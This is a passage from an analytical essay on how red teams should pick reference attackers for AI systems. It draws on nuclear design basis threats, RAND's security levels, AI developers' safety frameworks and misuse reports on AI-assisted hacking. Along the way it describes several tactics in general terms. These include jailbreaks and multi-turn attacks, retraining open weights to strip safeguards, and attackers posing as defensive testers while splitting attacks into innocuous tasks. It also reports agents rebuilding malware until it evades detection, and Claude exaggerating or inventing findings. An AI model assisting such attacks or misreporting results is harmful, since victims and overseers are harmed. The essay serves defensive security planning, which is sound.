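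Their more lasting point is that researchers rarely measure the money and effort an attack takes. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of those gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Researchers usually counted queries to the target instead, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so counting days instead might have changed the ranking.

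Real systems also have defences around the model. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, point out that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues give Facebook's spam detection as an example. Its outer layers block bulk attacks, so an attacker who needs thousands of tries may never reach the most advanced model at the centre.

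People who favour testing against observed attackers conclude that a defence can be worth having even if it only stops attackers who know little about it, because such attackers are more common. People who want the strongest possible test disagree. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, for example, the filter PIGuard held up against old attacks, but their adaptive search usually got past it. Those who want the strongest test would call the filter broken, while those who go by observed attackers would first ask how many of the people attacking this product can run such a search, and how much ordinary work the filter disrupts.

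### Realistic attackers for chatbots and agents

Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), at the data and evaluation company Scale AI, applied this thinking to language models in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*. They think a red team should ask how many malicious users there are, what those users want, how much computing power they have, whether they know which model they face, and whether they can keep probing it.

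What a red team should be allowed to do depends on the product. When testing a closed model, it should get a limited number of queries, since the developer may notice a real attacker and patch the model or ban the account. Red teams should be free to retrain an open-weight model, because a little retraining is generally enough to break the safeguards. Wang and colleagues also want red teams to hold long conversations with chatbots, as users do, as well as look for single messages that work. Models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns.

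Testing against realistic attackers can therefore still require a strong red team. For open-weight models, this standard leads to much the same test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, although OpenAI chose its test by looking for the worst case. The two approaches differ more for closed models, because Wang and colleagues think the red team should also test bans and monitoring.

Their realistic attacker is still based mostly on reasoning about what people could do. Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, instead analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, along with reports on major breaches. From these they chose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on unknown software flaws. They divided each into seven stages, from researching the victim to doing the damage, and asked which stages took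 attackers the most resources. They expected the main danger from AI to come from reducing the resources those stages require.

Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the resources needed to repeat 13 attacks since 2010, including the Stuxnet sabotage of 2010 and the SolarWinds espionage of 2020. For each stage of an attack, they estimated how many days a Google security specialist of moderate skill would need without AI tools, plus other expenses. Any stage that took at least 10% of the total counted as a bottleneck. Weaponisation, the work of preparing the tools for an attack, was a bottleneck in nine attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance, or researching the target, was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%.

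These figures suggest that a model that helps with only one stage has a limited effect on the total cost of an attack. If AI made weaponisation free and changed nothing else, the average attack would still cost almost two-thirds as much as before. But for an attacker who could not have managed that stage at any price, the help could make the attack possible. The estimates are rough because only one or two experts estimated the cost of each attack before a round of comments. The 13 cases were also chosen for their exceptional impact, so they may not be representative of everyday crime.

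Rodriguez and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 private hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, a score that is now out of date. Its success rate was higher at avoiding detection (40%) than at exploiting software flaws (about 6%), although evaluators had focused mostly on exploitation. The method is still useful to a red team, which can start with a known group's habits, add what analysts know about where attackers use AI, and give its testers AI help at the stages where tests show it saves the most work. The resulting profile goes somewhat beyond what the group did last year, to what it may soon be able to do.

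### When the past is a poor guide

Attackers who take the easiest route reveal very little about what else they could do. A burglar who walks in through an open door may also be able to pick locks. If a developer blocks every simple jailbreak, some attackers will give up and others will move to the next easiest method, which nobody had seen them use because they had never needed it. Observed behaviour therefore gives a lower limit on an attacker's ability. It also comes only from the attackers somebody noticed, which is a particular problem with AI companies' reports on misuse.

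Practitioners can fairly reply that most defenders have not yet closed the easy routes of attack. Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* quotes a commentator who counted 469 successful tactics across 13 CBEST tests, an average of 36 per test. The firms tested are important financial firms with large security budgets, yet red teams modelled on known attackers still found plenty for them to repair. A stronger red team would have added to the list without showing the firms what to fix first.

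That answer works for common attacks, which provide new evidence every year, but not for rare catastrophes, such as someone using a model's help to make a biological weapon. Suppose investigators had watched closely for three years and seen no such attack. If attacks happened at random at an average rate of one a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. Three years without an attack can therefore barely rule out a rate of one a year, and a far lower rate would be intolerable if each attack might kill thousands of people.

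Threat-led testers can reply that they weigh impact as well as probability, as CBEST's founders intended. But when there are hardly any cases, they estimate the probability from expert opinion about what an attacker would need, and the profile describes a hypothetical person. That may well be right, but it gives up the main advantage of this approach, which is that it models real attackers.

Another worry is that a red team working from a profile will only copy what is in it. If the catalogue lists six techniques for a group, the testers may try those six and miss an easier way in. To prevent this, the ECB describes the scenarios as "not a prescriptive playbook", tells testers to combine the techniques of several attackers, and expects them to find another route when one is blocked. One of the chosen scenarios, which the ECB calls "scenario-X", may also depart from the intelligence and use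 methods that nobody has seen yet. The EU rules allow no more than one such scenario, so in a test with three scenarios, at least two must start from known threats.

The ECB's advice fits the economic assumption behind the whole approach, which is that attackers look for the cheapest route that works. If they do, a red team that copies their last route isn't behaving like them. The team should take the attackers' budget, skills, access and aims from the profile, then look for the cheapest route itself, including routes the attackers haven't found yet. The owner can then learn about a particular kind of attacker even if the test uses new methods.

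Profiles also go out of date, and AI can make this happen quickly. In May 2025 the NCSC expected AI tools to help novice criminals "from a low base". By April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues had found that AI agents made serious hacking possible for people without expertise. A bank that finished its test in early 2025 may not have to run another until 2028. The commentator in Professional Security called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and wanted firms to add automated testing and continuous monitoring between them. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep revising their set of typical attacks as criminals and models change. An AI developer that can see how people misuse its own service has less excuse for waiting, and could revise its profiles with every new model.

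## The case for fixing a reference attacker in advance

Some attacks are too rare for analysts to profile and too damaging for anyone to learn from afterwards. To prepare for these, people who favour fixing a reference attacker in advance start from the possible loss instead of past cases. They ask which outcome would be intolerable, who could plausibly cause it, and how many people, how much money and what inside help those attackers might have. The defence then has to withstand the attacker described in their written answer, whether or not anyone has seen one.

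Agreeing on a written description of the attacker before the test settles arguments that would otherwise follow it. Without one, the system's owner can complain that the testers had unrealistic advantages if the red team gets in, or claim to be safe from everybody if it fails. An agreed description also lets the test end in a pass or a fail, an outcome the ECB avoids in its tests of banks. Supporters acknowledge that a stronger attacker might still get through, but they want somebody to have accepted that risk openly.

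### Design basis threats

Governments have protected nuclear sites this way for decades. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the term "design basis threat" for a description of the insiders and outsiders who might try to steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant. Operators use this description to design their protection and then to evaluate it.

The IAEA's guide *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) assigns much of the work to the state. Intelligence agencies, police and regulators first assess who has the motive, intention and capability to attack. Officials then exclude groups that pose no credible danger and turn the rest into a list of attributes, covering how many attackers might come, what weapons and vehicles they would bring, what they know about the site, whether they can attack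 its computers, and whether an employee would help them.

The state then makes a policy decision about which of these attackers the operator must withstand with its own guards, fences and alarms. It may weigh the consequences of an attack against the cost of protection. The state keeps the main responsibility for stronger attackers and plans to meet them with police, soldiers and intelligence work. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires power plants to withstand well-trained attackers who are willing to die, who may strike at several points at once, and who may have inside help. A separate rule excuses plant owners from defending against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government. A plant owner therefore knows which attackers it must be able to withstand.

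Mock attackers test the result in regular exercises. The state also reviews the description of the attacker from time to time, and sooner if an event changes its view of the threat, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* applies similar reasoning to AI companies, but as advice that no regulator enforces. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to one of five categories of attacker, OC1 to OC5. SL1 should probably stop an OC1 amateur, SL2 should probably stop most OC2 professionals, and so on up to SL5, which is meant to counter the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

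Each level adds to the one below. At SL1, a company mostly needs to use modern cloud services and standard security products competently. At SL2, it keeps the weights only on servers, guards the data centres and brings in outside reviewers. SL3 is a bigger step, because the attacker may be an employee. The company cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, has them use software that resists copying, and builds two independent layers of defence. At SL4, it isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

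RAND also asks for stronger red teams at higher security levels. At SL3, that means an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the design and code, and scenarios in which an insider attacks. Choosing a reference attacker therefore settles much of the red team's brief.

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND listed 38 routes that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. It asked its experts how likely each category of attacker was to succeed by each route, invited comments on the tentative scores, and held workshops where the experts could debate. The final scores roughly reflect the middle of expert opinion, excluding opinions that known attacks contradicted. The table shows three of the routes.

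| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing an employee or winning their cooperation | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting the attacker's own candidate hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

These are the chances for one operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection, and any step that brings the attacker closer to the weights counts as a success. An amateur has roughly an even chance of tricking an employee into doing something useful, but that falls far short of stealing the model. The second and third rows are less certain than the first because RAND's experts disagreed widely about bribery, infiltration and other attacks through people.

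RAND generally places a countermeasure at the lowest security level whose attacker has more than a 20% chance of succeeding without it. By that rule, protection against bribery starts at SL3 and protection against planted job candidates at SL4. The cut-off is reasonable for one attacker, but the risk grows with the number of attackers. If a route's true chance of success is 10% and ten groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

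### Secrets that fit in a conversation

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme from weights to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. At that pace, a rival who stole a year's worth of them could get the same performance with about a third of the computing power.

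Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five more security levels, one for each of the same attacker categories, and identify 44 routes of attack. A company can choose different reference attackers for different assets. If it thinks spies are more likely to go after its weights than its insights, it might protect the weights against OC4 and the insights only against OC2.

Ranking attackers by capability is less useful for protecting insights than for protecting weights. A thief who wants a leading model's weights has to move an enormous file without anyone noticing, but a researcher can give away an insight in a casual conversation or a conference talk. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human routes as highly feasible for every category of attacker from OC1 to OC5. An amateur may overhear the same remark as a spy, so for insights, the tier the company picks matters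 less than whether the red team tests people as well as computers.

The main proposed remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The lower levels are close to ordinary good practice. Some measures at the top two levels may be impossible without government help, which brings AI companies close to the nuclear arrangement, where the state takes over above a certain threshold.

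### Whom the AI developers have chosen

AI developers' safety frameworks describe both a user whom a model might help to cause harm and an attacker who tries to get past the safeguards or steal the weights. Only the attacker can serve as a reference attacker for a red team, though the same person may play both roles.

Most of the frameworks describe the user in more detail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared its members' thresholds for dangerous hacking ability and found that they focus on how a model helps people with little skill. The frameworks generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although the forum notes that such groups may be able to do the greatest harm. Microsoft is a partial exception, since its "Critical" level includes a model that helps an expert, well-funded attacker against hardened targets.

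Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which attackers its security is meant to keep from stealing its model weights. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The security protections covered criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees and untargeted attacks by states, but not state programmes that target the company specifically. In May 2025, Anthropic also excluded all insiders working for a state and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state.

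In the changelog that now accompanies its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explained that the weapons danger it had in mind came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, more likely than theft to bring this about, and said that few employees were in a position to steal the weights. This argument properly chooses the attacker by considering the harm at stake. However, a single employee who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not take the weights back, though it could patch a jailbreak.

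In the February 2026 revision of its policy, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. It argued that a developer who pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, in effect since July, was still the latest on Anthropic's website on 2 December 2026.

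That version covers states and insiders again, but mostly in its recommendations for the industry rather than in Anthropic's own commitments. If an AI could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons or AI itself, Anthropic recommends that its developer show that the AI could not make users backed by top-tier states, or insiders including the chief executive, significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this unilaterally, but it promises to meet the standard if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, and to match their protections if they all have strong ones. Its own plans include ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers and AI-assisted monitoring of its staff.

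Anthropic suggests security at roughly SL4, which RAND designed to stop most *standard* operations by leading states. But a leading state that badly wanted such a model could mount a top-priority operation, which only SL5 covers.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. RAND's threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer that adopts SL2 therefore excludes much the same attackers as Anthropic did in 2025, but less visibly.

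OpenAI has been the least specific. For biological and chemical weapons, its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 describes the user as a "novice". The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog. The framework's thresholds for hacking describe what the model can do but don't specify an attacker. The same post criticizes the security controls for being mostly general principles. A red team can't tell from a principle such as "Zero Trust" whether it should act as a student or a spy agency.

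### Attackers a company cannot stop

If a company has already conceded that a determined state would get in, a test against one can look like a waste of money because everybody knows the result in advance. The testers will also imitate a state poorly, since even the Pentagon struggles to play a foreign one. A realistic test of insiders means deceiving or tempting the company's own staff. The same money might fix several weaknesses that criminals would otherwise use.

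But a defence that fails to stop an attacker can still do some good. A test can show how long the intruders went unnoticed, how far they got, what they never reached and what resources they needed. Those resources matter even to a state. The leading states run OC4 operations routinely but OC5 operations only rarely. If stealing from a company takes an OC5 operation, a state will try only when the company is among its very highest priorities. And if the test shows that a routine operation would succeed, the company's leaders can ask the government for help or decide not to build what they cannot protect.

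The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 shows what such an attacker can bring besides technical skill. Hackers took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism's November 2026 report on Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, staged sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacked tool was the only new element and the other steps needed no AI.

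The thieves had time to target the company's staff before the AI tool. A red team with a few weeks and no permission to approach staff would not have tested that attack. It might have probed the tool from outside and found nothing.

The sums involved also support choosing an attacker based on what is at stake. RAND cites claims that North Korea spends about $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, so this one theft brought in roughly eight years' worth or more. It was also more than six times the top budget in RAND's OC5 category. Anyone who considered what Binance's holdings were worth to a thief could have predicted an attacker willing to spend far more than an ordinary gang. Analysts working from past cases would also have suspected North Korea, because the FBI had already blamed it for a $1.5 billion theft from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. The case therefore supports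 testing against patient attackers more than it supports any particular method of choosing them.

It also complicates the habit of ruling out insiders. An outsider can get in through loyal employees by deceiving them or taking over their accounts. RAND makes a related point about SL3, where measures against disloyal staff also reduce the risk from outsiders posing as staff. A company that excludes malicious employees from its reference attacker should still let the red team start from an employee's login. This takes little effort, and nobody has to stage an interview or offer a bribe. The ECB's leg-ups work the same way and have the same limit.

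Developers can approach state-level strength in a similar piecemeal way when they test safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for working jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* explains that the company might one day face attackers more sophisticated than it could simulate, including state-sponsored teams. Anthropic reported reaching the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Several hundred bounty hunters make a useful reference attacker because a developer can count what they find. But nobody knows whether they are as good as a state's team, which would not report its findings to the developer.

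### Who draws the line, and how long it holds

Critics suspect that the reference attacker will turn out to be whichever attacker the owner can afford to stop. Nuclear security gives them some evidence. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its design basis threat after 2001, its staff softened some of their proposed changes after the industry objected to the cost. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in *Nuclear Power Plants: Efforts Made to Upgrade Security, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Design Basis Threat Process Should Be Improved* (2006) that the process created at least the appearance that the industry had influenced the assessment of the threat.

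AI companies are more exposed to this suspicion because they both pick the attacker and pay for the defence. Anthropic narrowed its list of insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. The timing doesn't establish its motives, and its stated reasons concerned threats rather than cost. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company made such a change because it had thought harder about its attackers or because it had run out of time.

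Supporters reply that cost is a legitimate consideration once the threat has been assessed. The Accountability Office recommended separating the people who assess the threat from the people who hear the industry's complaints. Analysts can then describe the attackers as they find them, and someone with authority can decide publicly how many of them the owner must withstand. Anthropic's 2026 policy partly follows this approach by printing the company's plan next to the standard the company thinks safety requires, so that anyone can see the gap. Critics can answer that the old policy at least required the company to close that gap.

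Someone other than the company could choose the reference attacker. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including the nuclear one, and sketched several options for AI. In the strictest, a government body would set requirements for high-risk developers, partly to protect against state attackers, and run its own penetration tests. They expect this option to provide the most security and place the greatest burden on the industry. An industry-run certificate would be less of a burden, but its standards might have to be weaker to attract members. Under self-regulation, they expect standards to vary between companies, which would leave buyers comparing results from tests based on different attackers.

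Another complaint is that the document goes out of date. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework its foundation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework by August. That month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's highest level for hacking. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

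Frequent revision keeps the reference attacker up to date, but a company that can revise it whenever it likes hasn't fixed it in advance and can change it to suit itself. The nuclear practice of reviewing on a schedule, and after events that change the threat, is a fair compromise, provided the company can't also revise the attacker because a red team has just got in.

An early version of Anthropic's policy set specific figures for dangerous-capability tests, such as using 1% of a model's computing power for elicitation, the work of getting the model to show its full ability. In October 2024, the company replaced them with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, because it had found that new research could make specific methods obsolete. The general requirement won't go out of date, but testers can't use it to plan how much effort a test needs until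 someone specifies figures again.

The hardest problem is that an attacker can grow stronger while the description stays the same. In 2024, RAND's experts gave an amateur (OC1) at most a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw, and an OC3 group 60% to 80%. If an AI agent raises the amateur's chances to the group's level, a defence built for OC1 is no longer adequate. Sperisen and colleagues' findings on novices with AI agents suggest that this is already happening to some degree. RAND anticipated part of this, and marked social engineering, password cracking and all five of its AI-specific attack routes as ones that could change very rapidly.

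Supporters of a fixed reference attacker can keep its people, time and money the same for years, but analysts have to re-estimate what an attacker can do with those resources at least whenever a much stronger AI model comes out. The description should also name the attacker's AI tools. For example, a red team can follow the brief "one professional with several weeks, $10,000 and the best open-weight model available in December 2026", and the date helps readers see when it is outdated.

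## What misuse reports reveal about attackers' skill

Estimating what attackers can do with today's AI requires recent evidence, some of which only AI companies have. When an intruder uses AI to prepare an attack on a bank, the bank's investigators see what the intruder did to the bank, but the AI company's investigators can also read what the intruder asked for beforehand, including questions that a skilled person would not have needed to ask. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described North Koreans who used Claude, the company's model, to get and keep remote programming jobs by fraud. An employer would have seen only the finished code, but Anthropic judged from their use of Claude that they could not do basic technical work without it.

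Misuse reports cover only the users a company caught, and skill helps users avoid getting caught. People who design red teams would like to use the reports as a survey of attackers in general, but there is disagreement about how much the attackers in them resemble those who weren't caught.

### Counting techniques in 832 banned accounts

Most misuse reports are collections of cases, but Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tried to produce counts in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or the company's investigators had found them. They excluded other accounts banned that year if they had too little detail to identify the user's methods.

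They summarised each account's activity and matched it to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the tactics, or goals, they looked for. Most users wanted help with preparation. About two-thirds had the model work on malware, and a similar share had it disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means spreading between machines inside a victim's network.

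Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm the user asked for, and the harm that followed or could have followed. Guru and colleagues add these factors, whereas risk analysts traditionally multiply them because an attack that lacks one will fail. They describe a user who clearly means harm and gets Claude to write working malware, but has no known victim. With invented marks out of ten, that user might get 8 for profile, 9 for the model's contribution and 0 for harm. Multiplying these marks gives zero, which drops the account off the list, while adding them gives 17 out of 30, which keeps it on the list while there is still time to act.

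Adding the scores suits a company deciding which accounts to investigate, but the total is hard to use for setting a red team's strength. On the same invented scale, a capable criminal who got little help (9, 2 and 5) and a beginner who got a great deal (2, 9 and 5) both score 16. Guru and colleagues point out that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It also doesn't measure what the user did with other companies' models, or what the user could have done without Claude, which takes a controlled trial to find out.

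### Higher scores, much the same skill

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. Most accounts in the second half were medium risk, so at most about 6% could have been high or critical.

Attackers may really have become more dangerous. Guru and colleagues saw users shift toward work inside networks they had apparently already entered. Searches for accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9% and automated theft of data by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes are small compared with the jump in scores, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that jump. Models also improved over the year. Because the model's contribution is part of the score, a user with the same skill and plans could score higher by getting better help. That user would be more dangerous,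 but the higher score would not be evidence of greater skill.

Guru and colleagues removed their rating of each user's technical skill from the score, to avoid comparing skill with itself, and then measured how closely the rating tracked what remained. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques a user tried had a correlation of 0.27 with the score and accounted for about 7%. The choice of product made no measurable difference, and 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used the model for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

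Guru and colleagues conclude that the usual signs of a serious attacker are weak guides to how much an AI model will help. This is a fair reading of their data, but it is easy to read too much into it. Once skill is removed, the score mostly reflects how worrying the request was and what harm it might do. A beginner and an expert can ask for equally worrying help and still have very different chances of breaking into a well-defended network.

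The sample could also hide a link between skill and harm. If the most skilled users do the most damage and are also the best at avoiding detection, they would be missing from the 832 accounts, and skill would look less important than it is.

### The espionage campaign of 2025 and its critics

Anthropic's best-known case shows how little a count of techniques can reveal about an attacker's skill. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to GTG-1002, its label for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Guru and colleagues later gave the group the maximum score of 100, even though it had used only 30 techniques,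 about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones.

The group stood out for how it organised the work. Its operators told Claude they were security professionals doing defensive tests, and their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, mainly to review the findings and approve the next step. The group used mostly ordinary open-source tools. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

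The human share of the work looks larger once the preparation is included. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the software around the model was the hardest part and that people had done it. He also thought that without AI the campaign would have taken a team of about ten, which is the headcount of RAND's OC3 category, the level of criminal syndicates. The case is therefore good evidence that a capable, well-funded group can use AI to do much more with the same staff, but it provides little evidence about what someone without such a group behind them could do.

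Many security specialists disliked the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as server addresses, that help other defenders look for the same intruder. Klein said Anthropic had shared these traces privately with companies and research labs. CyberScoop also quotes Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, who credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which could have been done as well with ordinary tools.

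Other critics questioned the motives of Anthropic and of the attackers. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose maker was likely to notice, and suspected that the group wanted publicity. If Saade is right, the case is a poor guide to how states normally use AI, because a group that wants to be noticed behaves differently from one that is hiding.

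The group's use of ordinary tools was never much of an objection, and Lawfare called it exactly what one would expect. The broader suspicion that Anthropic had presented routine automation as something more also looks weak now that Google and the British government have reported attackers using similar agents. Easterly's complaint still holds for this case, because nobody outside Anthropic can work out from the published account how much the group gained from the model.

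### A spy and a hacktivist

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) went much further, arguing under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" that AI had closed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals. Anthropic had made a similar point in August 2025, when it wrote that people with few technical skills were using AI to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The new report covers cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and for some of them it includes the technical traces that critics had found missing the year before.

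In one case, a Russian-speaking operator used methods and chose targets that fit Russian state espionage. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the activity to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. The operator went after more than 20 organisations, mostly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole the design of a drone's vision system from a manufacturer. The operator used AI at every stage. When a security product detected one of the operator's tools, AI agents altered and rebuilt the tool until it went undetected again. The operator intervened mostly to adjust the agents' instructions.

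At the other end of the scale, Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause. In the spring of 2026, this one person spent a month using stolen access to Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. The hacktivist got into several websites through a previously undocumented flaw, and built a searchable database to expose people connected with the targeted political movement.

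By headcount, this person belongs in one of RAND's two lowest categories, but getting into 14 organisations in one campaign is more like the work of a gang. This case alone is enough to show that a red team would test too little if it modelled a lone attacker on what one person could do by hand.

The hacktivist's skill is harder to judge. Anthropic reports that the hacktivist built a custom scanner and directed a set of AI agents, but doesn't say what the hacktivist could do before using AI. Someone without colleagues or money can still be skilled. The same caution applies to another group in the report, whose automated research turned up more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. Two of its members were undergraduates, but not necessarily amateurs. They were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for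 a job in offensive hacking.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes the finding more accurately than Anthropic's own headline. The evidence supports calling the attackers "small", but these cases can't show that they were "unsophisticated".

### A flaw that criminals found with AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a case that no AI company could have found in its own records. Well-known criminal groups were planning a mass break-in together. They had a program that exploited a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The flaw let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second login check on a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google worked with the maker to disclose the flaw, and thinks it may have stopped the attack before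 it began.

Google's analysts had high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model to help find and exploit the flaw, though they didn't think it was Google's own model, Gemini. They based this on the style of the exploit code, which was full of tutorial-like explanations, was laid out like a textbook example, and included an official-looking severity score that the model had apparently invented. The flaw was also of a kind that language models are well suited to finding. It was a mistaken assumption in the targeted software's logic, which automated scanners tend to miss because it doesn't cause a crash.

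This is good evidence about one group of criminals, but it can't reliably show how many others do the same, because a more careful group would have cleaned up the code. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network that did something similar with text by asking ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. Analysts who look for signs of AI in attackers' files will mostly find the attackers who didn't remove them.

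### How far the conclusions conflict

OpenAI reached a less alarming conclusion than Anthropic. In its October 2025 report, it found no evidence that threat actors were using new tactics or that its models had given them "novel offensive capabilities". The people OpenAI banned were adding AI to their existing methods. One Chinese-language group used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in several languages and to fix its tools. OpenAI judged the group technically competent but unsophisticated, partly because it discussed encryption in detail yet protected its traffic with a simple key that never changed.

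Britain's NCSC reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using agentic frameworks that developers had originally written for red teams. These frameworks let a model use tools and carry out many steps by itself. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. But the agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people working without these frameworks, and they cost little to run.

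Misuse reports consistently describe attackers using mostly known techniques. Anthropic states that none of the operations in its September report relied on an entirely novel technique. Verizon analysed data on banned Claude users for its 2026 data breach report, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved less common techniques with few earlier examples of malware, according to theCUBE Research.

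Much of the apparent conflict comes from different uses of the word "capability". OpenAI used it for the kinds of thing an attacker can do. The NCSC wrote that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but also that the frameworks amounted to "an uplift in capability", which makes sense only if the second phrase refers to how much an attacker can get done with existing techniques. RAND's categories describe attackers by people, time and money, so a large saving in labour matters to anyone using them, even if every technique is old.

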